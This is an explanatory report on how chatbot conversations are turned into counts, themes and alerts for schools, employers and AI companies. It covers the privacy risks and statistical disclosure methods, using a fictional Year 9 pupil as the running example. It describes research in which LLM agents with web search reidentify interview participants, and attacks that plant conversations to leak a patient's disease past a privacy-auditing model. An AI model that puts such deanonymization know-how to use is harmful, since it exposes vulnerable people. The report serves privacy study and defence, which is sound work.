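# Privacy risks when AI systems summarise user conversations for institutions

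## What institutions see of their users' AI conversations

Schools, universities, employers, health services and AI companies run software that analyses people's conversations with chatbots and passes the results to someone who took no part in the conversations. A result may be a number, such as how many pupils used ChatGPT last week, a short summary of what a group of people has been asking, or an alert that a particular user seems to be in danger. Vendors call the screen that shows these results a dashboard. People who work on AI safety use the term "oversight telemetry" for the logs, counts and alerts that an institution collects to check that an AI system and its use are safe.

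Someone who opens the dashboard, or reads a report made from it, may be able to work out who wrote what, even if no names appear. This matters because people tell chatbots things they would not put on a form. *Most Kids Use AI Chatbots, Some Seeking Advice on Sensitive Topics* (Vilcarino, 2026) describes a survey in which many young people had turned to chatbots for guidance after confusing or harmful online experiences, some of them sexual.

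### Why schools want the reports

Several companies compete to sell American school districts software for monitoring pupils' use of AI. Lightspeed Systems (2026), a Texas company that sells web filters and monitoring software to schools, presents its AI Governance Dashboard as a way to answer school boards and parents who ask which AI tools pupils use and whether anyone has vetted them. GoGuardian (2026), a competitor, says districts can also check pupils' chats for cheating and catch pupils who type personal information into a public chatbot. Staff who catch pupils this way also read the personal information.

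Pupils also use chatbots that their district never set up. Education Week (2026) reported in September that Google's Gemini was the only chatbot open to pupils of all ages in American schools. Microsoft's Copilot is off by default, but districts can turn it on for pupils aged 13 and over. Anthropic bars minors from Claude, and OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers runs on personal accounts. Monitoring companies therefore collect the text from the pupil's device. Lightspeed, for example, uses a browser extension on district devices to record the exact prompt and reply.

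Teachers and parents also receive some of the results. Lightspeed Systems offers teachers and counsellors a view of AI use in each classroom and offers parents a list of the AI apps their child has opened, according to its *Blocking AI isn't a strategy. Governing it is*. In April 2026, Securly, another American school-filtering company, announced its own tool for sharing such information with parents.

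### Two school dashboards

Securly launched its dashboard in November 2025. According to its help page, *AI Transparency Dashboard*, the screen opens with the number of chats, distinct users and "deflections", which are occasions when a filter steered a pupil away from something the district restricts. Each figure appears beside the one for the previous period. A course filter narrows the view to a single subject, such as History. Securly estimates the course from the classes each pupil takes, and warns that some chats are assigned to the wrong course. The dashboard also has a graph of use by platform and a heat map by day and hour.

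Further down, the dashboard shows data on individual pupils rather than groups. A list of "top deflected users" ranks pupils by how often the filter turned them away, and gives each pupil's total number of prompts and the categories of content involved, such as drugs or bullying. The dashboard hides the pupils' email addresses until the viewer clicks an eye icon.

According to its product page, *See how students are actually using AI*, Securly offers views by school, grade level or classroom, and lets teachers read the prompts their pupils enter. Administrators see every class in the district. Teachers have no access until the district asks Securly's support team to grant it, and then they see only the classes they teach. This keeps pupils' data away from staff who have no reason to see it, but it also means teachers always see data from a small group of children they know well.

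Lightspeed's AI Governance Dashboard, in early access since July 2026, pulls together data from the company's web filter, its safety-monitoring service and its record of which apps pupils use. Administrators open it from the Lightspeed console. It covers five areas:

- the number of prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, by tool, school, grade level and subject
- safety alerts from AI conversations, in categories such as self-harm, bullying and weapons
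- time that pupils spend in AI apps
- requests that the district's filter blocked
- the AI apps in use, with the number of users of each and whether the district has approved it

The underlying products show finer detail. Lightspeed Systems says that a "roster sync" ties activity on a device to a campus, a grade or an individual user, and that staff can search the feed of prompts and replies by user, tool or date. The company recommends the feed for settling disputes with parents who are sure their child did nothing wrong, and adds, "That's not about surveillance." When the company announced the feature in *How K-12 Districts Can Monitor Student AI Use Without Blocking It*, it restricted the prompts themselves to district "Owners", an administrator role.

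Neither company states a minimum group size, the smallest number of pupils for whom the software will show a figure. The software may apply an unstated minimum, though that would be odd alongside a ranking of individual pupils.

Securly has published two counts of the student AI conversations that pass through its system. *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covered 1,196,304 conversations by 116,950 pupils in 1,312 districts. The update, *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), covered 2,252,476 conversations by 193,603 pupils in 1,454 districts from 1 December 2025 to 17 April 2026. Between the two counts, the number of districts rose by 11% and the number of pupils by 66%. In those 138 days, Securly's safety monitoring flagged 47,429 prompts for possible self-harm, violence or bullying.

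Each district sees only its own share of these large totals. The update's figures average about 133 pupils and 1,550 chats per district. About 22% of the chats triggered a deflection, nearly always because a pupil tried to get the AI to do schoolwork. Sexual content accounted for 1% of the deflected chats and drugs for 0.5%. An average district would therefore have about three deflected chats about sexual content and fewer than two about drugs over the whole period. Districts differ enormously in size, so the actual numbers will vary, but counts of one, two or three must be common on these screens.

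### Universities, employers, health services and AI companies

Universities and employers can get similar reports from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes "Task insights", a feature that sorts conversations into broad types of task and topic and can compare departments. The comparison omits departments with fewer than ten members, and nobody can read individual messages there. But from the same console, an administrator can download a spreadsheet with each user's name, email address, number of messages and rank within the organisation. The spreadsheet does not include the content of messages, though OpenAI provides raw logs through a separate channel. For breakdowns that the dashboard does not provide, OpenAI suggests exporting the reports and combining them with the institution's internal data.

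Microsoft sets a similar limit in its Copilot Dashboard for employers, which by default gives figures only for groups of ten or more. An administrator can lower that minimum, but not below five. The school companies publish no minimum group size for children.

A hospital that licenses Copilot for its staff is, for this purpose, an employer like any other. If it also offers its patients a chatbot, the privacy risk is greater, because the topic of a patient's chat can alone be a medical fact. On a small ward, a count of chats about HIV medication can reveal something the patients may have told nobody else.

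AI companies also study their own users' chats and publish some of what they find. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026), based on what the company calls a privacy-preserving analysis, reports that people hold as many as 70 million conversations a week with ChatGPT to test what they know. It also reports that American messages about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million a week.

### Counts, themes and alerts

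These products mostly produce counts, themes and alerts. A count is the number of people or chats with something in common. A theme is a group of similar conversations for which a model writes a title, such as "Trouble sleeping before exams", and a short description. An alert flags a particular user's conversation to a staff member or a parent.

A count can expose someone only through its size or through comparison with other numbers. A theme is a written description, so it can also include personal details. For example, a theme that mentions pupils "caring for a mother with multiple sclerosis" may fit only one family in the school. Whether such a phrase reaches the dashboard depends on how the model condenses the chats.

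An alert is meant to identify a person. Lightspeed's specialists phone the district and open a case containing the flagged phrase, a severity rating and a screenshot. Because anonymity would defeat the alert's purpose, the privacy questions are who receives it and whether the reason for sending it was good enough.

GoGuardian's "prompt visibility" feature, which is on by default, shows staff usage figures, AI-written summaries and pupils' names on one page. The page opens with the total number of interactions, the number of active students and the "Top User", the pupil with the most AI activity. Below these, staff can search for a pupil by name. Every conversation except Google searches is labelled "Concerning", "Appropriate" or "Needs Context". Opening a conversation shows an AI-written summary beside a transcript with the pupil's name. GoGuardian warns that the summary can be wrong and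 tells staff to read the transcript before they act. Unlike a theme, each summary covers one named pupil's conversation.

When an administrator can open the transcripts, there may be little privacy left for a count to protect from that administrator. But reports reach more people than transcripts do. Lightspeed advertises "board-ready" reports, and American school boards generally meet in public, so a figure on an administrator's screen can end up in front of teachers, parents and the local newspaper. Counts and themes have to keep users anonymous to these readers, who cannot open the chats.

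### How a person shows through a figure

A cohort is the group of people that a figure or theme describes, such as one year group in a school or the night staff of a ward.

An identifying detail is a fact that doesn't identify anyone by itself but can when combined with others. Suppose a swimming club circulates an anonymous complaint from "a girl of 13 who is left-handed and speaks Portuguese at home". Each detail fits many people, but if only one member fits them all, anyone who knows the members can tell who complained. Linking supposedly anonymous information to a particular person is called reidentification.

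Attribute disclosure means learning something private about a known person from released information, even when no record is singled out. For example, if a club announces that all six of its lifeguards failed the first-aid test, anyone who knows that Tom is one of them learns that he failed, even though the club published no individual results.

Removing names from the data does not settle either matter. Securly says the data in its two analyses "contains no PII" (personally identifiable information, such as names) and was de-identified before the counting. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, reported on the first analysis and described two pupils who had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or asked it about suicide. Securly "unmasked" both and informed district officials. That may well have been right for the two children, but it also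 means that somebody had kept a way to link the chats to names. Klein's readers could not tell who the two were among 116,950 pupils.

### Twenty-four children and seventy million conversations

Those readers differ from the district officials mostly in what they already know. A fictional school has 96 pupils, 24 in each of four year groups. In one term, its AI system labels some pupils' chats "wellbeing", a category that might cover poor sleep as well as something much more serious.

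| Year group | Pupils | Pupils with chats labelled "wellbeing" |
|---|---|---|
| Year 7 | 24 | 12 |
| Year 8 | 24 | 15 |
| Year 9 | 24 | 3 |
| Year 10 | 24 | 11 |
| Whole school | 96 | 41 |

The 3 in Year 9 is easier to link to particular people than OpenAI's 70 million conversations a week. Nobody who reads OpenAI's figure has a list of the people behind it or knows more than a tiny fraction of them, and the published number would be the same if one person had stayed away from ChatGPT that week. If one of the three children had kept quiet, the Year 9 figure would have been 2. The Year 9 tutor has a list of all 24 children, and probably knows which of them has been crying in the toilets and whose parents are separating. A tutor who already had three children in mind will take the 3 as confirmation, rightly or wrongly.

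Pupils can use what they already know to identify each other. A girl who is one of the three knows that the other two are among her 23 classmates. If her best friend has told her about a similar chat, she has only one left to identify among the remaining 22.

Large counts can also reveal information about individuals when they cover most of a group. In Year 8 the count is 15 out of 24, or 62.5%, so a neighbour who knows only that a girl is in Year 8 can guess that she had a "wellbeing" chat and will more likely than not be right. In Year 9 the same guess would be wrong seven times out of eight. If the count in Year 8 were 24, the neighbour would know for certain that she had one.

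## How conversations become themes, and which personal details survive

Several models and filters process a chat before any part of it reaches a dashboard. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to find out what people use its chatbot Claude for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described each step and printed most of the prompts in *Clio*. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three outside research groups designed their own studies with it this spring.

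A company that sells dashboards to schools could run Clio's steps on pupils' chats, although Clio was not built for that purpose. At the fictional school of 96 pupils, Oksana joined Year 9 in January, when her family moved from Ukraine. One evening she writes to the school's chatbot: "I'm 13 and we came from Kharkiv in January. My mum has MS and I get up all night to check on her. Today I fell asleep in physics. How do I stay awake?" Suppose the pupils have 1,000 chats that term and the company runs Clio's steps on all of them.

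### From a chat to a sentence

Clio first produces facets, which are single facts about each conversation, and groups those rather than the chats themselves. An ordinary program counts the messages, but for most other facets Claude reads the whole conversation and answers a set question, such as what the user is asking for, which languages appear, or how worrying the conversation is on a scale from 1 to 5.

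When the answer is free text, Anthropic's prompt limits it to two sentences. It prohibits all proper nouns and personally identifiable information, such as names, locations, phone numbers and email addresses. The prompt also tells the model to be descriptive and not to avoid sensitive topics, because Anthropic uses the same system to look for harm.

Oksana's facet might read: "The user asked how to stay awake at school after nights spent checking on a mother with a chronic illness, having recently moved from abroad." As instructed, the model has left out her age, her city and the name of the disease, but her Year 9 teachers would still recognise her.

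Oksana's shorter facets could be just as revealing. If she had written in Ukrainian, the language facet would contain only the word "Ukrainian", and she may be the only pupil who speaks it. Clio's interface lets an analyst break a theme down by language, but Anthropic hides any combination of theme and language with too few users. A school dashboard that offered the same breakdown without that rule could identify her.

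### From sentences to groups

Clio next turns each free-text facet into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even when they have no words in common, like "I can't sleep" and "lying awake at night".

An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups, a number the analyst chooses. It places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns every facet to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its facets. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Tamkin and colleagues adjust k to the size of the dataset and keep the values secret, because knowing them would help people who abuse Claude work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed.

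With 1,000 chats and k set to 20, the school's groups average 50 chats. K-means assigns every chat to a group, so an unusual chat joins the nearest one, even if it fits poorly. The wording of the facet determines which group is nearest. Oksana's sentence mentions sleep, school, illness and moving country, so it could plausibly join a group about any of these. Suppose it joins a group of 40 chats from 19 pupils about tiredness.

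Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Without the account minimum, one person who wrote 30 chats about the same worry could fill a theme alone. Anthropic has not published either minimum. If the school's minimum is ten pupils, the tiredness group passes. If Oksana's chat had been placed in a group of three pupils who look after relatives, the threshold would have removed the group and protected her.

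### Writing the theme

A larger model, the 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description for the group. It reads 50 facets drawn at random from the group, plus the 50 facets outside the group closest to its centre, so that it can tell the group from its neighbours.

Anthropic instructs this model to leave out private information and to choose a name that reflects most of the facets rather than one or two. Both instructions protect Oksana. But the model must also be specific and distinguish the group from nearby ones, which unusual details do best.

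The size of the group matters here too. In a theme of 5,000 chats, any one facet has a 1% chance of being among the 50 that the model reads. In a theme of 100 chats the chance is one half. Oksana's group has only 40, so the model reads every facet in it, including hers. It might then write:

> **Get advice on tiredness and poor sleep.** Users asked how to sleep better and stay awake in lessons. Some were worried about exams, and some had recently moved from abroad or were caring for a parent.

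The second "some" is one child.

Clio also sorts the themes under broader headings, such as "advice on health". The broad heading contains no details about Oksana, but a reader can open it to see the specific themes underneath.

### The model that checks for private details

Before an analyst sees a theme, another model rates its privacy from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify an individual, and a 2 means it could identify a specific organisation or community. A 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. A 4 means identifying someone would take a lot of extra context, and a 5 means the text is entirely general. Tamkin and colleagues treat 3 and above as acceptable.

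Oksana's theme would probably score 4 or 5 because many people have recently moved country or care for a parent, but her tutor has only 24 names to consider. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it identifies a small group, such as a village of 100 people, which is bigger than the whole school. An auditing model that reads only the description cannot apply that definition, because the school's name is at the top of the dashboard, not in the description.

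Anthropic leaves out the thresholds and the audit when it uses Clio to find people who break its rules, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A school that buys a similar system would have to ask which of these protections the vendor has switched on.

### How Anthropic tested Clio

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio sorts chats correctly by giving it synthetic chats whose topics they already knew. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude divide them into narrower ones and generate conversations for each, 19,476 in total across 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the chats without access to the categories, then matched each of its small themes to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was lowest for Georgian, at about 93%.

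On a second set of 19,488 synthetic chats about worrying topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The paper suggests this was partly because Claude is evasive about such topics, which also made the chats themselves worse.

The 94% is good evidence that Clio gets broad topics right, but weaker evidence about how it describes the people in each theme. Oksana's chat would count as a success if Clio put it under "health", no matter how she was described. Claude also wrote the chats it sorted, and teenagers' spelling, slang and jokes are probably harder to sort.

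Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. When a conversation included something harmful, the model tended to keep that part in the summary.

To test privacy, the team ran the auditing model on a sample of 5,000 real conversations at three stages. It rated about 10% of the raw conversations as private, meaning a score of 1 or 2. After Claude had reduced the conversations to facets, it rated about 1.5% as private. Nearly all the finished themes scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored lower.

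These results depend on the auditor, so the team also tested it on 1,237 theme descriptions. Models and people had inserted fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into 630 of them. The auditor classified 98% of the descriptions correctly. This shows that it can detect explicit details such as an address, but not that it would flag three ordinary facts that together fit only one person.

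In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on a mixture of public chats and synthetic medical ones, and planted conversations designed to draw a particular patient's disease into a theme. They collected 163 themes from which they could correctly read the disease. The auditing model flagged none of these themes and gave more than half of them 5, the top score for privacy. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions had no names or places, that age and sex are common information, and that the symptoms were generic.

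Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from a test by privacy researchers at Imperial College London. Before publishing the themes from the three 2026 studies, Anthropic gave them to the researchers, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. Two of the studies drew on about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations each, and the third on a similar number from Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that the researchers could not reidentify anyone, but did link one theme to a popular open-source project because the description had kept phrases peculiar to it. Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users and change how the model writes descriptions so that fewer distinctive phrases get through.

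This is reassuring about themes drawn from a large, scattered population. Oksana's school lacks the two conditions that protected privacy in the audit. Every reader knows whose conversations the themes could come from, and the readers have information that is not on the web. Anthropic's staff also read every theme in the three studies before releasing it. A vendor that updated themes every week for as many districts as Securly covers would need many people to do the same.

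### Fixed labels instead of free text

OpenAI used categories instead of written themes in its study "How people use ChatGPT". According to the HBS AI Institute, software removed identifying details from the messages before models sorted them, so no researcher read what users had written. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the study covered 1.5 million conversations. Annamalai and colleagues write that OpenAI used five classifiers, each with a fixed list of up to 333 labels, and published only results that combined data from at least 100 users.

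A classifier that must pick from a list cannot output "recently moved from abroad" unless somebody put it on the list. It would label Oksana's chat "health advice" or something like it, without the details. This is an advantage over Clio, and in a school I expect it to provide more of the protection than prompts that ask a model to be discreet.

A fixed list of labels misses any topic its author didn't think of. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to catch uses that nobody had predicted, and it uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. A school with fixed labels would learn how many pupils asked about vaping but could miss a new online dare until somebody added it to the list.

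Labels can also identify people when a dashboard combines them. Annamalai and colleagues point out that with so many labels, a rare conversation can stand out by its labels alone. The labels "Health advice", "Ukrainian" and "Year 9" are harmless on separate lists but describe Oksana when combined.

OpenAI's minimum of 100 users guards against this, but a school could hardly use it. The fictional school has 96 pupils, so the rule would hide every figure, including the total. An average district in Securly's data, with about 133 pupils, could publish its total and perhaps one or two very common labels. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI's study also left out under-18s and education accounts. The study therefore offers no evidence about how well the labels fit children's chats.

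### What stays in the facet

In a Clio-like system, the later steps can only reveal what the first model leaves in the facet. To measure what it leaves in, Annamalai and colleagues took 100 fictional patients from a database of synthetic records. Each patient had an age, a sex, some symptoms and one of 47 diseases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a realistic chat for each one. Small models from four families then extracted facets from the chats, given Clio's instructions to leave out personal information. The table gives the percentage of chats in which each detail remained in the facet.

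| Detail left in the facet | Claude | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22% | 2% | 35% | 44% |
| Sex | 53% | 53% | 57% | 63% |
| Symptoms | 27% | 42% | 51% | 92% |
| Disease | 49% | 39% | 51% | 73% |

The patient's sex survived more than half the time in every model family. Claude Haiku 3, the model Tamkin and colleagues had used in Clio, left the disease in about half the facets.

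Some personal details are unavoidable in a summary. If someone asks about meningitis, a summary of their question that omits meningitis is not much use. The prompt also lists phone numbers and locations as examples of what to leave out, but not age, sex or illness, so a model can include those without contradicting any explicit example. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio claims to protect privacy in a much broader sense than its list of examples. Tamkin and colleagues' definition supports them, since it covers anything that could identify a person or a small group.

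The figures look far worse than the 1.5% in Anthropic's own test, but the two tests had different starting points. The auditor found nothing private in about nine in ten of Anthropic's raw conversations. Among the rest, 1.5% of the total means that roughly one in seven still contained private information after summarising. The auditor also applied a more lenient standard, since it tends not to flag an age, a sex and a disease.

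Haiku 3 dates from March 2024, and newer models may follow the instruction better. But with the same prompt, Gemma kept the age in 2 chats out of 100 and Qwen kept it in 44. A vendor that switches to a cheaper model can therefore change what its dashboard reveals about pupils without editing its prompt.

A facet is an intermediate product, and in Clio no analyst normally reads it. Whether its details go further depends on the theme writer.

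### Themes that quote users

Some systems skip the careful rewriting and illustrate each theme with an example from the chats. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested how much this reveals. Mehta generated 3,000 short synthetic conversations on 24 topics and hid "canaries" in about 60% of them. A canary is a unique made-up string, such as an email address or phone number, that can appear in a summary only if the system copied it from a chat.

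The conversations formed 54 groups, of which 52 contained at least one canary. When the summaries quoted representative messages, the summaries of 50 of those 52 groups included a canary. Each summary quoted only a few messages, so 51 of the 1,835 canary instances leaked, under 3%. A user's chance of exposure was therefore small, even though nearly every group's summary exposed someone.

Mehta then added two defences. The system published only groups of at least 25 conversations, and a filter removed anything that looked like an email address, phone number or postcode. No canary reached the published themes, but the number of themes fell from 54 to 32. The 22 themes the school would have lost were the small ones, where an unusual problem is most likely to appear.

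The zero result has three limitations. Mehta applied both defences together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The filter included patterns for strings that looked like canaries, so it was set up to catch the kind of string being tested. The threshold counted conversations rather than people, so a single pupil with 25 chats could have met it.

Pattern-based filters detect personal details by their format, such as the @ sign and dot in an email address or the number of digits in a phone number. Identifying details often have no recognisable format, as in "the new girl from Kharkiv". Mehta acknowledges the problem and gives the example of a developer whom a summary describes by city and by the date of a post about a startup.

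A better filter uses a model trained to recognise names of people, places and organisations. It would replace "Kharkiv" with "[place]", leaving "the new girl from [place]". Those ordinary words still identify Oksana because she is the only new girl in Year 9, and cutting the phrase to "the new girl" wouldn't help. To catch this, a filter would need to check each description against the school's register, including joining dates and countries of birth. The school would then be giving the vendor more personal data in order to protect the pupils' privacy.

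### Language models that work out who wrote a text

Until recently, linking an anonymous text to a person the reader did not already know took time and skill. Several studies in 2026 tested whether a language model with web search could do it.

Three of these studies used the same data, transcripts of 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 with some details redacted. In the interviews, an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used the 125 interviews with scientists. One model picked out the 24 in which the scientist discussed published work. Another searched the web for matching publications and gave each match a confidence rating. Li checked the seven matches with the highest rating by hand and accepted six. Some of the matches were dissertations, which have only one author. Each attempt took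 about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

In several interviews no single answer was enough to identify the scientist, but the AI interviewer asked follow-up questions, and the answers together were enough. Chatbots that pupils use for advice also ask follow-up questions.

Li reported the results to Anthropic, which replied that the participants had consented to the release of the raw transcripts and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

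Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, repeated the attempt with a different system on 33 of the scientists. The system named 11 of them, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real participants, so these judgements, though careful, are unconfirmed.

Lermen and colleagues tested the system on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The links let the researchers check the system's answers. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked the system who each person was. It identified 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly. The researchers warn that people who link to their own profile are easier to identify than people who want to stay anonymous.

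In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate is probably a better guide to a typical participant's risk than the figures for scientists, whose work is described in detail online.

Wen and Li also tested whether removing names helps. They generated synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew each person's identity, and chose 143 interviews in which at least one model could identify the person. Masking the names of people, places and organisations changed 0.42% of the characters. The most successful model, Kimi K3, still identified 85.3% of the people, down from 97.2%. Across twelve set-ups, the average identification rate fell from 75.1% to 62.0%. Rewording the masked text lowered the average to 45.9%.

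The models relied on ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's job combined with a project and the years they worked on it. Replacing such details with plausible false ones worked better, averaging 34.2%. A school could not use that defence, because a counsellor would read about problems that no pupil has.

These studies apply most directly to records about one person, such as GoGuardian's summary of each conversation, if a school shared it with the name removed. A theme is much harder to trace to an individual, since it is two sentences long and mixes many people. Children also have fewer publications and professional profiles for a model to find. The Year 9 tutor doesn't need those to recognise a pupil, because the tutor already knows who moved house, whose mother is ill and who fell asleep in physics.

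Wrong guesses also do harm. Wen and Li found that when a model had the right person in its search results but gave a different answer, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time. A teacher who guesses wrongly from a theme similarly attributes the chat to a pupil who didn't write it.

### When the theme is wrong about a child

Sometimes a reader correctly identifies the child behind a theme, but the theme is inaccurate. Anthropic's guidance for its outside researchers explains how this happens, and most of it applies to schools.

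One cause is a question that assumes every conversation contains an answer. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to describe each user's attitude to running. Claude will find one in every conversation, and may decide that a person who wants book recommendations dislikes running because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if a school sets its system the question "What emotional difficulty is this pupil showing?", a boy who wants help with biology homework on insomnia may be recorded as "anxious about sleep". He could then be one of the three Year 9 pupils counted in the "wellbeing" column.

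Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to have a separate classifier pick out the relevant conversations first. It strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm if researchers have done neither.

Theme titles also often sound more serious than the typical chat in the theme. Anthropic's prompt for naming themes includes the line "clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", which makes sense for a team looking for abuse. Claude also tends to name a problem when someone asks it to look for one. Together, these lead Claude to label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". In a school, "tired in lessons" could become "signs of neglect at home", which would be a serious accusation against Oksana's family.

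The threshold can make this worse because Anthropic merges some groups that are too small to publish, so one theme may cover quite different activities. Suppose the tiredness group had only six pupils and the system merged it with a group of five who had asked about caffeine pills. The new theme, "Find ways to stay awake, including stimulants", would have 11 pupils and pass a minimum of ten. Oksana would be harder to find in it, but anyone who did find her would wrongly believe she had asked about pills.

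Each conversation also goes into only one theme, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Because the models' wording varies, two runs on the same chats produce different groups. Oksana's chat could count as "sleep" in March and as "caring for relatives" in April. A counsellor who compared the two months would see a rise in young carers that had not happened. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and written themes to illustrate the results.

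Tamkin and colleagues found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their theme, which would be about 30 of the school's 1,000 chats. But they measured this on themes about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic did not validate facets that judge a user's emotional state in that work, and it says nobody should cite the published accuracy figures in support of them. Schools that want to know how pupils are feeling are asking for this kind of judgement.

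The privacy protections make the mistakes hard to find because, as Anthropic notes, no one can compare chats with their assigned categories when no one may read them. Its outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's users. Anthropic withheld one entire facet from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the results. GoGuardian's staff can check a summary against the transcript, but only because they can read everything the pupil wrote.

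## Minimum group sizes and hidden counts

A census table or a set of exam results can give away one person's answers when a group is small. Statistics offices were preventing this long before chatbots existed, using methods called statistical disclosure control. The same methods would also work on the counts in a school dashboard. At the fictional school, 41 pupils had "wellbeing" chats: 12 in Year 7, 15 in Year 8, 3 in Year 9 and 11 in Year 10. The Year 9 count needs protecting because it is so small.

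### Hiding Year 9

The simplest method is a threshold, the minimum a count must reach before a school shows it. With a threshold of ten, the school replaces a count of 3 with a dash. Statisticians call this primary suppression.

Any reader can recover the hidden count by subtraction, because 41 − 12 − 15 − 11 = 3. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Statistical Methods for Protecting Personally Identifiable Information in Aggregate Reporting* (2010) reviewed how American states published test results. In 38 states, the reports hid the results of small groups but gave enough figures about other groups for a reader to work out the hidden results. In one of its examples, a school hides the reading results of eight low-income pupils, and subtraction shows that all eight fell short of the "proficient" level.

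The usual remedy is complementary suppression, which means hiding a second count. The *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), from England's Department for Education, tells researchers who work on children in care to hide the next smallest number. At the school, that is the 11 in Year 10. Subtraction then gives only the sum of the two hidden counts, 41 − 12 − 15 = 14.

A reader who knows that the threshold is ten can narrow down the two hidden counts further. If both are below ten, each must lie between 5 and 9. Otherwise, one lies between 10 and 14 and the other between 0 and 4. The "next smallest" rule narrows the second case for a reader who knows it. A count that the school hid only to protect another cannot exceed the smallest count still shown, Year 7's 12, so it must be 10, 11 or 12, and the count it protects must be 4, 3 or 2 respectively.

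The reader still can't tell which case applies or which year group is the small one, but the labels can reveal both. If the dashboard prints "<10" for Year 9 and a plain dash for Year 10, the reader knows that Year 9's count is 2, 3 or 4.

For most other data, the Department for Education has researchers change the total to the sum of the visible figures instead. The school would print 38 and leave Year 10 visible. But 38 is wrong, and if the true total of 41 appears in a report to the governors, a reader can subtract to find the hidden count. The Department also lets zeros stay visible by default, so readers can infer from a dash that at least one child in Year 9 had a "wellbeing" chat.

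### Merging, rounding and ranges

The school could merge Years 9 and 10 and report 14 pupils out of 48. Readers would learn the same total as they do from complementary suppression, without having to interpret two dashes. The Government Analysis Function, which advises analysts across the British civil service, recommends redesigning tables in this way because it is easy and leaves the remaining counts exact. However, the counsellor could no longer see whether Year 9 differs from Year 10. Merging three terms into a year would keep the year groups separate, but the figures would come too late to help anyone that term.

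Rounding to the nearest five changes the year-group counts to 10, 15, 5 and 10, and the total to 40. Year 9's 5 could stand for anything from 3 to 7, unless the dashboard also gives a percentage calculated from the true count. The Department for Education's rules for data linked to universities round counts to the nearest five and hide percentages for groups of fewer than 22.5 people. A year group of 24 just clears that limit, so its percentage would be shown as 13%, which can only mean 3 of the 24 pupils.

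The 10-5 rule used by Britain's Office for National Statistics combines the two methods by hiding counts below ten and rounding the rest to the nearest five. The school would show 10, 15, a dash, 10 and a total of 40. Subtraction gives 5, but every figure in the sum carries a rounding error, so the true count could be anything from 0 to 9, the same range the dash implies. Because the total is rounded, the school doesn't need complementary suppression and can still publish an approximate figure for Year 10.

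Rules like these make counts less accurate. The Office for National Statistics tried the 10-5 rule on a table that broke down a sample of the 2011 census by sex, age, country of birth, religion and region. The rule altered more than 80% of the counts. The total change was about ten times as large as when the agency added small random amounts to the counts, a method it generally prefers.

It still describes the 10-5 rule as useful for sensitive topics, because a visible small number encourages people to guess. When the agency asked volunteers to try to identify people in planned census tables, their average confidence in a match was 74%, even though they knew the agency had protected the figures. A parent who sees a 1 beside "self-harm" may be just as confident, and just as willing to name a child.

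A range such as "11–19%" hides the exact figure but keeps its rough size. Top coding puts everything above a certain point into one range, such as "90% or more", and bottom coding does the same at the low end. These methods reduce a risk that thresholds don't address. If all 24 pupils in Year 8 had "wellbeing" chats, the count would pass a threshold of ten but reveal that every pupil had one. With top coding at 90%, the reader would know only that the number was 22, 23 or 24.

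### Where three, five and ten come from

The reason for a minimum of three is that a count of one describes a single person, and with a count of two, each person can subtract themselves and learn something about the other. With three, nobody can do this alone. The U.S. Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions* on disclosure avoidance, first issued in 2012, says many statisticians regard three as the absolute minimum. It mentions minimums of five and ten as ways to lower the risk further, but does not require any threshold or method.

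The argument for a minimum group size of three assumes that people do not share what they know, so it fails when a Year 9 girl's best friend has told her about a similar chat.

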